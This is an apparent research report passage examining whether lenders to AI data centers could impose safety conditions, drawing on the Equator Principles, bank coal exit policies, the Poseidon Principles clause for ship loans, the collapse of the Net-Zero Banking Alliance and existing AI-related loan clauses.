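A Designated Country is a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, that also appears on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The Equator Principles website listed 35 of them on 1 August 2026, including the United States. Hyperion, Lake Mariner and the Vantage campuses are therefore in a Designated Country, as is Volta's project in Norway.

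EPFIs treat a country's wealth and OECD membership as signs that its laws are adequate, and don't examine the laws themselves before designating it. But a rich country may have weak rules on a particular risk or may relax its rules. In September 2020, 28 civil society groups wrote in *Removal of Designated Country Status during Global Pandemic* (2020) that policy changes during the Covid-19 pandemic had made the distinction between designated and other countries arbitrary. They cited an order the US president issued that June.

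EP4 partly answers this objection. A lender must now consider the specific risks of a project in a Designated Country and decide whether any IFC standard could serve as guidance in addition to local law. The law firm Milbank's *The New Equator Principles* (2020) says this ends the assumption that a promise to obey the law is enough for environmental and human rights issues. The lender still decides how much to require beyond local law.

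An AI safety standard with the same rule would mainly require American developers to obey American law. Lenders could then penalise illegal conduct, but the standard would add little wherever the law didn't require safety testing.

### Whether adoption changed loans or projects

A lender that sets a standard could lose borrowers to lenders who ask for less. Research on loan prices offers some reassurance. The largest US banks adopted the Principles at different times, and *The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, uses the banks that had not yet adopted them to estimate how loan prices would have moved without them. The study found that loans from adopting banks had significantly lower spreads, especially where the lenders had more experience of project finance and faced more competition.

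Using loans from many countries, Power and Tandja-M. (2025) also found in *Does it pay to be Green?* that borrowers from adopting banks paid lower spreads. They argue that a company can show its commitment to environmental and social standards by borrowing from such a bank. On the $700 million loan, even a spread 0.1 percentage points lower would save the SPV $700,000 a year, which might cover the consultant and the annual reports.

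The Principles may not be the cause of the reduction. Careful companies may prefer to borrow from banks that have adopted the Principles, and they might have received good rates anyway. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that adopters were significantly larger than other banks and had different social, ethical and environmental policies. It concluded that banks adopt the Principles to signal responsible conduct. If the banks that adopt the Principles were already strict, some of the difference between their loans and other banks' loans would have existed anyway.

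The result might not extend to AI either. A mine that local people accept is less likely to face protests and delays, so an environmental review can protect the lender's money in a way that a safety test may not.

Cheaper loans don't show that projects did less harm. In 2020, BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, looked more directly at 37 projects that EPFIs had financed in high-risk industries such as oil, mining and hydropower. The Principles call for projects of this kind to have both a process for consulting communities and a way for communities to complain. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) reports that it found evidence of at most one of these in 24 of the projects, and of neither in 16 of those 24.

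The figures aren't a failure rate for all EPFI projects, because BankTrack chose industries where trouble was likely and some borrowers may have consulted people without publishing anything about it. But communities can't use a complaints process they don't know exists. In a second study, which covered nine projects, affected communities told BankTrack that consultation was unsatisfactory and that they couldn't get redress. Safety conditions could likewise be in the lenders' rules, and perhaps in the loan agreement, without outsiders being able to find any sign of them at the site.

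### Secrecy and weak policing

EPFIs must report each year how many transactions they have closed under the Principles, by category, industry and region. They must also submit the names of projects that received project finance, but only if the client consents and local law allows it. BankTrack calls the reporting of names patchy and blames the consent requirement. The public often can't find out which data centers an EPFI has financed under the Principles, let alone read the covenants.

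Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* says the central office publishes signatories' reports without verifying the data or how signatories apply the Principles. Its present staff could hardly verify them. Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* puts the secretariat at the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees and the 2026 annual fee at £7,500. That fee would raise £945,000 a year from 126 institutions to supervise lending worth many billions.

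Full members of the network must now commission an independent review at least once every three years and publish a summary. The reviewer looks at a sample of transactions and tests whether the institution's procedures meet its duties under the Principles. This improves on self-reporting, though a sample can miss a deal that goes wrong.

In 2019 BankTrack also joined 79 civil society organisations and partners in calling for a central accountability mechanism to hear complaints about the banks themselves. The Equator Principles Association, which ran the Principles at the time, promised to consider one. According to BankTrack, the Association's chair later said it would not be created. Under a disclaimer in EP4, the Principles create no rights for, or liability to, anyone. A community harmed because a borrower broke its covenants can complain to the borrower, but only the lenders can enforce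 the loan.

The Association did make concessions on other points. In 2017 BankTrack and other groups launched a campaign after EPFIs financed the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, and the Association began revising the Principles the next year. Its *EPA response to feedback received during review of EPs* (2019) listed stronger human rights commitments, a climate risk assessment, wider coverage of corporate loans and a new approach to Indigenous consent in Designated Countries. The Association also arranged for one lender in each syndicate to coordinate the reporting of names, and in 2021 it published its own database of projects. BankTrack welcomed the database but thought EP4 had failed to meet the campaign's aims, which included ending EPFI finance for new fossil fuel projects.

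Public pressure over one pipeline helped start a revision of the Equator Principles, so a serious AI accident at a data center with well-known lenders might do the same. But people could see the pipeline and find out who was financing it, whereas a dangerous model might run on computers in many buildings, and the public might never learn which banks had financed them.

### The departure of the big American banks

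JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the Principles in early 2024. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, reported the reasons they gave. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation. JPMorgan said it had its own experts and procedures and no longer needed to be a member. Bank of America stressed its ability to make independent decisions about risk. All four said the Principles would continue to inform their work.

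None of the departing banks blamed politics, but Republican politicians had been suggesting that membership of such groups could breach antitrust law. Saldinger (2024) reports in *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* that the banks left after the organisation changed its governance and its rules for members. The Association ceased to exist as a legal entity in the same year. The banks' explanations and the political one could both be true, since new rules can give a bank a convenient moment to leave a group that has become a liability.

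BankTrack reports that membership fell from 138 to 126 by June 2026 and that the Nordic bank Nordea left that April. The departures did not lead to a general collapse. Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) listed Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada among the members that remained in March 2024. Germany's Commerzbank joined in 2025, and the Equator Principles (2026) news page records that Sweden's export credit agency joined in September 2026.

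The departures matter for AI mainly because they include banks that lead data center financing. JPMorgan co-led the $38 billion of loans for Vantage's campuses, and Related Digital chose Bank of America to lead the financing in Michigan. Neither bank is now required to apply the Principles, although both may still use similar rules of their own.

Banks that remain in the Equator Principles can still affect loans that a former member arranges. Suppose JPMorgan arranges $10 billion of project finance for a data center and expects EPFIs to provide $4 billion of it. They have promised not to lend unless the project complies, so JPMorgan must either get the borrower to comply or find $4 billion elsewhere. *Self-regulation in Collaborative Environments* (2016) argues that banks with a voluntary standard press other members of a syndicate to adopt it, because otherwise they do more work than their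 partners on the same loan. That pressure depends on the EPFIs' money being hard to replace, so it would have been stronger during the pullback of autumn 2026 than a year earlier.

The Principles give the remaining members a common procedure, but members can't use the Principles to organise a refusal to lend. Under their current antitrust statement, each EPFI must make its own decisions, may not propose a collective boycott, and should assume that any client could comply given enough time and willingness.

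### The 2026 guidance for data centers

In May, the Equator Principles (2026) issued guidance on data center projects, written by the engineering firm Arup. The guidance creates no new requirements, so an EPFI that ignored it would still comply as long as it followed EP4. It is still the closest thing lenders have to a shared view of what to ask a data center borrower.

Arup recommends that lenders initially assume a data center's risks may be significant, and lower its risk category only if the borrower supplies good evidence. Arup works through three hypothetical examples.

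| | Campus of about 1 gigawatt | Site of up to 80 megawatts | Refit of about 5 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Undeveloped land in a dry region | Former industrial site | Existing commercial building |
| Who runs the computers | A technology company that rents the site | The owner, for several tenants | The owner, for its own use |
| Category | A | B | C |
| What lenders look at | Water, local consultation, the tenant's lease, outside power plants | Noise, air pollution, wastewater, local consultation | Refrigerant leaks, old equipment, efficiency |

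The first example is the most relevant to AI lending. The imaginary campus is in a Designated Country whose law doesn't require a full impact assessment. Arup concludes that local law is not enough and that the lenders should require an assessment and apply three of the IFC's standards. Its general reason is that data centers are growing faster than regulators can write rules for them, and lenders could say the same about AI models.

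#### Tenants the borrower doesn't control

In the same example, the borrower builds the shell and leases it to a technology company. Arup warns that such a borrower may have no direct control over the computers, which use most of the electricity and cause much of the environmental impact. It advises lenders to look for such gaps in control before they lend and to make sure that environmental and social requirements are passed on to the other companies involved. Lenders to the imaginary campus should examine the lease for performance measures, reporting duties and audit rights.

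This supports one premise of the case for lender leverage. Lenders already have official advice to reach a tenant through the borrower's contracts, so a flow-down clause on safety would use a familiar method. However, Arup expects borrowers to influence other companies only "to the extent possible", and the advice isn't evidence that any large AI tenant has accepted such a clause from a lender.

Arup reports that hyperscaler tenants often set strict environmental requirements for their landlords and demand detailed reports and the right to audit. Data center leases can evidently include conditions on conduct, backed by inspections. At present, the party with the most bargaining power, usually the tenant, writes those conditions.

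The Principles' treatment of carbon emissions suggests how little they require borrowers to report about tenants. Arup estimates that the electricity a data center uses can cause up to 80% of its lifetime emissions, before accounting for renewable power or offsets. A landlord that controls the equipment must report those emissions as its own. If the tenant controls the equipment, the emissions normally count as the tenant's, and the Principles don't require the landlord to include them. A landlord can therefore comply while leaving out most of the emissions from its own building. If lenders don't require a borrower to report its tenant's electricity emissions, even though electricity use is easy to measure, they are far from requiring it to report how the tenant tests its models.

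#### When lenders can still change something

Arup charts an EPFI's potential influence over a data center from first concept to closure. This influence is high while the developer is choosing the site and cooling system. It falls during construction, when small design changes may still be possible, and is low once the site is running and lenders mainly read reports.

The curve resembles the decline in banks' bargaining power as they pay out a construction loan, but part of the cause is different. A lender has little influence over a cooling system once builders have installed it. Decisions about AI safety come later. A developer that signs a lease in 2026 and moves in during 2028 may train its most dangerous model on the site in 2030, after the lenders have paid out the whole loan. Lenders can settle most of the question of water use during design, but to address AI safety they would have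 to obtain promises in 2026 about models that nobody had yet designed, and enforce them when their influence was lowest.

#### What the computers are for

Arup gives half a page to the use of data. It raises privacy and freedom of expression, and mentions governments that intercept communications, restrict content or shut down networks. It adds that data center operators usually don't control what other companies do with the services they host. Arup advises each EPFI to consider data use and the data center's intended purpose case by case, under the EPFI's own lists of excluded or sensitive industries.

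An exclusion list names the kinds of business that a bank won't finance. A bank that excludes certain weapons could use its list to reject a data center meant for designing them. But the list only helps if it names the relevant activity, and it is better suited to refusing a loan than to setting its terms. A bank that will finance a developer only if the developer tests its models needs to make testing a condition of the loan, and Arup doesn't suggest wording for such a condition.

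Arup does not discuss harm from AI models anywhere in the guidance. It describes AI as a source of demand for data centers and as a kind of computing that needs a lot of power and cooling. The omission follows from how EP4 defines its subject. Lenders assess a project's risks within its "area of influence", and affected communities are local ones. A model trained in Texas could help someone carry out a cyberattack in Japan, and the victims would not be a local community in any ordinary sense.

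Under EP4, an EPFI may still, at its sole discretion, investigate a project against additional standards relevant to the project's specific risks and impose additional requirements. A single bank could therefore ask about AI safety now, without waiting for a fifth version. BankTrack notes that the network announced a review of the Principles in 2023 but has not published a timetable.

### Which AI loans the Principles cover

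The Principles cover financing for projects, meaning developments at an identified location. Arup expects most new data centers to qualify. Much AI borrowing probably doesn't qualify, because it pays for chips or comes from bond investors. The table applies the wording of EP4 to the financings discussed earlier, though banks may classify individual deals differently.

| Financing | Within the Principles? | Main reason |
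|---|---|---|
| Vantage's campuses, $38 billion | Yes, for any EPFI that lends | Project finance loans for new buildings |
| Lake Mariner, $3.2 billion | Uncertain | A new building, but the money comes from bonds |
| Hyperion, about $27 billion | Uncertain | A new building, but the money comes from notes |
| Anthropic's chips, $34.5 billion | Probably not | Equipment for lease |
| SpaceX's chips, about $44 billion | Probably not | Equipment for lease, mostly paid for with notes |
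| Meta's bonds, $30 billion | No | General borrowing by a company |

Hyperion and Lake Mariner are hard to classify. EP4 defines project finance by what repays the debt, which in both cases is mainly income from one site, but it does not name bonds among the five products it covers. The Principles also apply only to institutions that have adopted them, so a fund manager that has not can buy the notes without asking any environmental questions. A bank that advises on such a deal could have duties if project finance was one of the options, but only to explain the Principles and ask the client to confirm that it will follow them.

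Chip financings look more like what EP4 calls asset finance, which is a loan to buy equipment, secured by that equipment. EP4 excludes asset finance, leasing and general corporate loans from its definition of project-related corporate loans. A lender could try to classify Anthropic's deal as project finance, since AI XPV repays its debt from the rent on the racks it owns. However, the racks are movable equipment bound for several sites, while EP4 describes project finance as paying for an installation such as a power plant. The chips consume most of the electricity that makes a data center an environmental concern, but the lenders that finance them probably have no duties under the Principles.

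The Principles cover some corporate loans but not others. Suppose a hyperscaler borrows $5 billion from banks for four years and assigns $3 billion of it to a new data center that it will own and run. Because most of the loan relates to that project, the Principles apply to an EPFI that lends $100 million, but not to one that lends $40 million, since an EPFI's own share must be at least $50 million. If the hyperscaler assigned only $2 billion to the data center and kept the rest for general purposes, the Principles would not apply to any of the lenders.

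Refinancing weakens coverage over time. The loans for Vantage's campuses fall due after five years, when the buildings should be finished. EP4 covers a refinancing only if the project is still incomplete, so the new lenders would have no duty to keep the old environmental covenants. The same is true of asset-backed notes that repay investors from data centers already in operation. A safety standard with this rule could stop applying at the first refinancing, while the tenant was training its models.

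The Principles therefore apply most clearly to loans whose lenders are furthest from the AI developer, such as the loans for Vantage's campuses. They probably don't cover Meta's bonds or Anthropic's chip financing, where the lenders are closer to the developer. An EPFI can choose to apply the Principles to financing outside their scope, but if it did so for a chip loan, the developer could borrow instead from a fund that hasn't adopted them.

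## What bank standards changed in coal and shipping

A borrower that dislikes the Equator Principles can look for a lender that hasn't adopted them. In coal and shipping, many lenders took the same position, and borrowers had to decide whether to look elsewhere. Many banks refused to finance some kinds of coal business. Ship lenders kept lending but put the same clause in their loans.

### Banks that refused to finance coal

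Between 2014 and 2021, 82 banks published policies that restricted their coal business, most with exceptions. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) scored each policy from 0 to 1 by the share of possible coal financings it would ban. Barclays scored 0.93 because it would finance no new coal mines or power plants and would gradually stop lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal. Mitsubishi UFJ scored only 0.14 because it ruled out little beyond new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops.

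Green and Vallee then looked at 486 coal companies, which produce about three-quarters of the world's coal, and nearly 20,000 of their loans and bonds from 2005 to 2021. They included bonds because most of the banks' policies covered underwriting (selling bonds to investors on a company's behalf) as well as lending.

A drop in coal borrowing after the policies would prove little by itself, since coal companies might have wanted less money anyway. Green and Vallee therefore worked out how exposed each company was to the policies, using the banks it had relied on from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed:

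exposure = the sum, over all its banks, of (the bank's share of the company's earlier financing × the strength of the bank's policy)

A company that had raised half its money through Barclays and half through Mitsubishi UFJ would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.54, once both policies reached full strength, compared with 0.14 for a company that had used only Mitsubishi UFJ. Two companies of similar size in the same country face much the same energy prices and coal regulations, so if the first company's borrowing falls further, its banks' policies are a likely reason.

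Exposed companies borrowed less. In the January 2024 draft, an increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies) reduced annual borrowing by about 20%. Green and Vallee put the figure at about 15% in slides from that September. They found no clear sign that companies made up the difference by borrowing from new banks or selling shares.

The policies also seem to have led power plants to close. After 2015, a plant was 41% more likely to retire in a given year if its owner's exposure was one standard deviation higher. For example, a 2% chance of closing that year would rise to about 2.8%. Exposure didn't predict closures before 2015, when few banks had coal policies, so it's less likely that these plants closed simply because they were in worse condition.

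The effect on emissions is less certain. The draft estimates that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions from coal power, without subtracting emissions from the plants that replaced the lost electricity. Green and Vallee suggest halving the figure to allow for this. The abstract of the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons for energy production.

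The borrowing result also depends heavily on five banks, which account for 88% of the weight in the estimate. If something else had hurt those banks' coal customers after 2015, the policies would look more effective than they were. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies were already borrowing less before the policies.

### Why coal companies struggled to replace their banks

CONSOL Energy, an American coal company, had a $400 million credit line from 14 banks. When it came up for renewal, nine of them left, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan, withdrawing about $282 million of commitments. In their slides, Green and Vallee attribute some of these exits to binding coal policies. The other five banks kept or raised their commitments, and five new lenders, mostly small regional banks, joined. Together they replaced about half of the lost commitments, leaving CONSOL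 with a $260 million credit line.

CONSOL had few other lenders to turn to because so many large banks had similar policies. The banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60% of the industry's debt. If they had provided only 10%, the remaining banks could have taken over their loans fairly easily.

Coal companies also relied on banks that had known them for years and understood their costs and managers. A new bank has to learn all this before it can lend safely, and it may suspect that the old bank left because the loan was bad. Large companies can often sell bonds or shares instead, but small ones have fewer options. Borrowing fell more among small companies and those that did little besides coal.

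Where coal was in decline, new lenders had little reason to spend months studying a coal company, because they could expect few future loans to justify the work. According to a Wells Fargo policy that Green and Vallee reproduce, coal's share of American electricity fell from 50% in 2005 to 30% in 2017. An index of American coal companies' shares lost more than 90% of its value between 2011 and 2017. Coal was still growing worldwide, however, so decline can't explain the result everywhere.

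The change took several years. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, said its banking relationships were strong, but in 2023 he said it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

### When refusal did little

*Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) examined earlier and narrower bank policies against mountaintop removal, mining that blasts off mountaintops to reach coal. It covered loans by the 80 largest coal lenders between 2000 and 2020. The policies didn't significantly change how often banks lent to these mining companies, how much they lent or on what terms, and the study found no sign that the policies reduced this kind of mining. Larger banks and those facing media attention were more likely to cut their lending. Haushalter and colleagues think banks announced the policies under pressure and to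 look greener.

Green and Vallee also cite research on Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pressed banks to drop customers in certain industries. Those customers fully replaced the lost credit, because only a small group of banks had to refuse them.

Banks have had much less effect on fossil fuels as a whole. *The challenge of phasing-out fossil fuel finance in the banking sector* (Rickman, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed $7.1 trillion of loans and bonds for coal, oil and gas companies. Banks provided $592 billion in 2021, compared with an average of $584 billion a year from 2010 to 2016. UBS, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and Norway's DNB cut their annual lending by more than 40% after the Paris climate agreement, but two Canadian and three Japanese banks, including Mitsubishi UFJ, increased theirs by more than 25%.

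These figures don't contradict Green and Vallee. Rickman and colleagues could not separate coal from oil and gas, so coal companies could have lost credit while oil and gas companies gained it. But the coal result is limited, because banks stopped financing many coal projects without reducing their total lending to fossil fuel companies.

Rickman and colleagues also modeled what would happen if banks left fossil fuel lending one at a time. When a bank leaves, its deals need replacement money from the banks that remain. Without limits on those banks' lending, nearly every deal survives. When the model caps how much each remaining bank can increase its fossil fuel lending in a year, the first departures still have little effect, but deals eventually start to fail quickly as the remaining banks reach their caps. This happens after fewer departures if the largest banks leave first.

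In the model, a refusal to lend had little effect when it was confined to one region. When all the banks in the European Union, Britain or Japan stopped lending, less than 20% of that region's financing disappeared, largely because American banks took over. The model is too simple to forecast real lending, but it suggests that a group of lenders can have almost no effect until it reaches a certain size, and a large effect after that.

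### A standard clause in ship loans

Lenders who sign the Poseidon Principles, a voluntary framework for ship finance, agree to measure how the ships they finance compare with international climate goals and to publish the result every year. The framework doesn't require them to refuse any borrower.

To score their loans, lenders need to know how much fuel each ship burns. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, collects this data from ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage on international voyages. But the IMO anonymises the data, and according to CMS's *Poseidon Principles and responsible ship financing*, shipowners don't have to share it with their lenders. The law firm Clyde & Co explains in *The Poseidon Principles* (2020) that a lender could not accurately score its loans without a covenant requiring shipowners to share the data.

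The framework therefore comes with a standard covenant. The version in Poseidon Principles' *PPA Standard Covenant Clause* (2026) lets any lender ask the shipowner for the previous year's data. The owner must supply the data at its own cost, normally by 31 July, along with a certificate that its fuel report met the IMO's rules. If someone else holds the data, the owner must get that party to supply it.

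The owner can also use the clause to let the organisation that checks the ship's fuel report send the data straight to the lender, so the lender doesn't have to rely on the owner's own copy. Poseidon Principles' *Accountability and enforcement* (2020) calls this the preferred method.

Borrowers have accepted the Poseidon Principles clause in real loans. Law Insider's *Common use of Poseidon Principles Clause in Contracts* found one version in 14 contracts, including loans to Norwegian Cruise Line. That version keeps each ship's data confidential but lets lenders use it in their published scores.

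#### How lenders score their loans

The lender calculates each ship's emissions per unit of carrying capacity and distance sailed. It compares this with the level the IMO's climate goals imply for a ship of the same type and size in that year. The portfolio score is the average difference, weighted by loan size.

Suppose a bank has lent $60 million against a ship that emits 20% more than its target and $40 million against one that emits 5% less. Its score is:

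0.6 × 20% − 0.4 × 5% = 10% above target

If the bank sold the first loan to another lender, its score would improve to 5% below target, but both ships would emit as much as before. A better score can therefore mean either that ships became cleaner or just that the bank changed which ships it finances.

#### Whether behavior changed

The 36 signatories of the Poseidon Principles, from 14 countries, hold nearly three-quarters of the world's ship finance, according to the group's *Global shipping finance transparency initiative reveals closer alignment with climate goals* (2025). A year earlier, Global Maritime Forum's *The Poseidon Principles' Annual Disclosure Report 2024* (2024) reported 35 signatories holding nearly 80%. The share may have fallen because other lenders grew faster. In December 2025 the group opened membership to private equity firms, hedge funds and banks that underwrite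 ship bonds.

Lenders changed their practices. The Global Maritime Forum's *Poseidon Principles Annual Disclosure Report 2025* (2025) says that signatories published results for 95% of eligible loans and that their average score against the IMO's minimum target improved by nearly eight percentage points.

It is harder to tell whether the loans made ships cleaner. Riviera, a shipping news site, notes that the IMO tightened its own emissions standards in 2023, so owners had reason to cut emissions regardless of who financed their ships. The reports also don't compare these ships with similar ones financed by other lenders. The clause itself doesn't require owners to cut emissions, so an owner that burned twice as much fuel as the year before would still comply if it reported the amount on time.

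### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance fell apart

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in 2021 with United Nations backing, made a much broader pledge to bring their lending and investments into line with net-zero emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner. Each bank chose which industries its targets would cover. At its peak the Alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

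In *Business as Usual*, Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024) tested whether the pledge had any effect, using European Central Bank records that cover nearly all lending to companies within the euro area. The Japan Times (2024) reports that members had cut lending to the industries they targeted by 20% since 2018, the same amount as other banks. Sastry and colleagues could rule out an extra cut of more than 2.6% by members.

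There is also no clear evidence that member banks persuaded existing customers to pollute less. Companies that relied on these banks were no more likely than others to set climate targets, and their emissions didn't fall significantly. Without a similar comparison for shipping, we can't credit lenders with the improvement in the Poseidon scores.

The Alliance had few ways to enforce its pledge. It could remove a bank that failed to report its progress, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear penalty for a bank that reported but missed its targets. Joining still improved banks' environmental and social ratings.

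Political pressure then made banks less willing to stay in the Alliance. Some American lawmakers claimed that membership broke antitrust law, and members began to leave after Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election. *Net growth via more coal power* (Oplas, 2025) lists six large American banks, six Canadian banks and three Japanese banks that had left by March 2025. Singapore Law Watch (2025) reports that banks feared lawsuits.

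The Alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In August it paused its work while members voted on whether to stop being a membership organisation. They voted yes, and the Alliance closed on 3 October, Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports. A similar group for fund managers survived by dropping its requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

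Some banks kept their own policies after they left climate alliances. In March 2025, Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reported that Wells Fargo had dropped its net-zero goals but the five other major American banks still had theirs. Each bank also wrote its own coal policy, so opponents can't end all the policies by closing one organisation.

A loan clause is harder to abandon than a pledge. A bank can leave an alliance by sending a letter, but a shipowner that agreed in a loan to share its fuel data must do so until it repays the loan or the lenders release it. A lender could still stop asking for the data and leave the clause out of its next loan.

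The Poseidon clause covers information that a lender needs "to comply with its obligations under the Poseidon Principles". If the lender left the framework, the owner might argue that the lender no longer had those obligations and could not demand the data. AI lenders could avoid this problem by writing the whole duty into the loan, without tying it to membership of any group.

### Whether AI lenders could do the same

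The three efforts differed in what lenders promised and in how easily others could check it.

| | Bank coal policies | Poseidon Principles | Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lenders promised | To refuse some coal financing | To collect fuel data and publish a score | To align lending with net zero by 2050 |
| Size of the group | Banks that had provided 60% of coal debt | Nearly three-quarters of ship finance | Over 40% of global bank assets |
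| What others could check | Whether a bank financed a banned project | A yearly score based on fuel data | Targets that each bank chose |
| Standard clause for borrowers | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Less coal borrowing and more plant closures | Better scores, but no proof of cleaner ships | No measurable effect, and closure in 2025 |

#### Market share

AI borrowers use many kinds of lenders, so a standard for one kind would leave out most of the debt. Hepp's estimates of outstanding AI debt add up to about $1.07 trillion. If every lender in project and data center finance joined a safety standard, the standard would cover only about 23% of that total.

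The standard could cover more debt if it also applied to bonds that banks underwrite, as most coal policies did. Adding hyperscaler bonds would bring the share covered to about 72%, close to the Poseidon signatories' share. But a company like Meta could probably find another bank to sell its bonds without a safety clause.

A few institutions appear repeatedly in the largest deals. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Mitsubishi UFJ have all arranged or led AI financings, and a standard that included them and Apollo would have significant influence. But all five banks recently left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and they would probably want to know how a safety standard differed from it.

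#### Something to measure

The Poseidon Principles were easier to start because shipowners already had to measure their fuel use and report it to the IMO. Lenders only had to ask for a copy of the data. AI lenders would first have to agree on what to measure and who should check it.

Lenders could still copy part of the method by asking for documents that a developer already has to give a regulator. This would add little work, and a developer that lied would risk trouble with the regulator as well as its lenders. But the documents would be only as useful as the regulator's requirements, and lenders would learn nothing from them about risks the law didn't cover.

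Refusing to finance coal also required less assessment of the borrower than a safety condition would. A bank can easily tell whether a borrower is building a coal power plant. To refuse only careless AI developers, it would have to judge how carefully each one works, and two banks could disagree about the same developer.

#### Standard wording

A standard clause saves lenders from negotiating a new one for every loan. It is also more awkward for borrowers to refuse, as the Poseidon clause is for shipowners, because other borrowers have accepted it. Standard clauses suit chip financing because a few firms hope to reuse the same structure for several developers.

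The wording would need to cover more than it does in shipping. A shipowner is responsible for its ship's fuel report, so it can usually provide the data itself. An SPV that owns a data center would have to get safety documents from its tenant, so the lease would need a matching clause before the tenant signed it.

#### Lenders outside the group

Few new lenders wanted to replace the banks that left coal. AI is different because investors expect it to grow, and a fund that learns how to value one developer's lease can use that knowledge in many later deals. Even after the pullback of autumn 2026, demand for SpaceX's chip notes was greater than the company needed.

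Private credit makes it even harder for banks to cut off funding by refusing to lend. A table in Green and Vallee's slides appears to show that exposed coal companies borrowed slightly more from lenders other than banks, but not nearly enough to replace the bank loans they lost. AI developers have access to far more private credit than coal companies did, and firms such as Apollo can organise deals that would once have needed a large group of banks.

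AI lenders can reach their lending limits, though, as they did when too many projects relied on rent from Oracle. These limits resemble the caps in the model of fossil fuel lending. A refusal by several large lenders could have much more effect at such a time than a year earlier or later, because other lenders would have less capacity to make the loans instead. Lenders can't plan on such a shortage, since it may end within months, while a developer's lease lasts for years.

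A condition is more likely to survive competition among lenders if it requires little extra work from borrowers. A shipowner gains little by changing lenders to avoid sending a fuel report it has already written. An AI developer might likewise accept a clause requiring it to share existing safety documents, even if other lenders didn't ask for them. A clause that could delay a profitable model by three months would give the developer a strong reason to borrow elsewhere, so the lenders imposing it would need a market share closer to the one banks had in coal.

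## What a safety condition in a data center loan could say

No data center loan appears to include a condition aimed at severe harm from AI. Most loan agreements are private, and CoreWeave blacked out part of one it published, so such a condition could exist without the public knowing. Such conditions are unlikely to be common, because the AI clauses that law firms recommend or journalists have reported either protect repayment or keep lenders out of legal trouble. Some of those clauses could still serve as models for a safety condition.

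### AI clauses in existing loans

In March 2026 the law firm Goulston & Storrs advised lenders on loans to companies that depend on AI. The advice, which appears in the National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026), suggests that these borrowers promise to maintain reasonable AI governance, internal controls and risk management policies. Lenders could also ask a borrower to state that it knows of no misuse of its models, and to report regulatory inquiries, lawsuits over AI and "material model failures".

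The wording would need little change to serve as a safety condition, but the firm recommends these terms because weak oversight could disrupt a borrower's business or damage its reputation. If criminals used a borrower's model to shut down a hospital that wasn't a customer, and the borrower lost no sales, a lender that cares only about repayment might not call this a material failure. A safety condition would have to define "material" by the harm to other people.

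Other advice to lenders is less related to AI safety. The law firm Sidley discusses minimum net worth covenants for AI companies and how to value their software. ProSight, an industry association, tells lenders that finance AI data centers to consider permits, the power grid, water, local opposition and how soon the hardware will need replacing.

Borrowers have asked for AI clauses too. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations during a disaster beyond its control, such as a hurricane or a war. Bloomberg's *Acts of God Meet Acts of AI* reports that private equity firms have recently sought similar relief for companies that AI disrupts. H.I.G. Capital got it in a €470 million loan for Terras Group, a German engineering and construction company. According to a person familiar with the deal, if AI hurt Terras's business and Terras missed an interest payment, it would still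 owe the interest, but its lenders couldn't act on the default while the disruption lasted. Lenders to Everllence, a diesel engine maker in which Bain Capital is buying a controlling stake, had similar wording removed.

This relief addresses the harm AI does to a borrower's income, so it again concerns repayment. But anyone drafting a safety condition would face some of the same problems. The Legal 500's *Acts Of God, Acts Of AI* (2026) advises lenders to settle what counts as AI disruption, how a borrower proves that AI caused its losses and when the relief ends. An AI developer could likewise dispute for months whether its model caused a cyberattack. A condition that only requires the developer to report a suspected link would avoid most of that dispute.

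### Clauses about who uses the chips

The closest thing to a safety condition is a loan term requiring compliance with American export controls on advanced chips. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a loan of up to $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms that make Bridge responsible for following the export controls and the Entity List, a US blacklist. The banks could declare a default if Bridge breached these terms. The wording is more specific than the usual sanctions terms, though the documents could still change. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, because American banks faced the greater risk if something went wrong.

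The Bridge loan shows that lenders will add conditions on the use of computing power to a data center loan within days of a change in the law. It also suggests that they do so when a breach could hurt them, since the banks with less legal risk did not change their loans.

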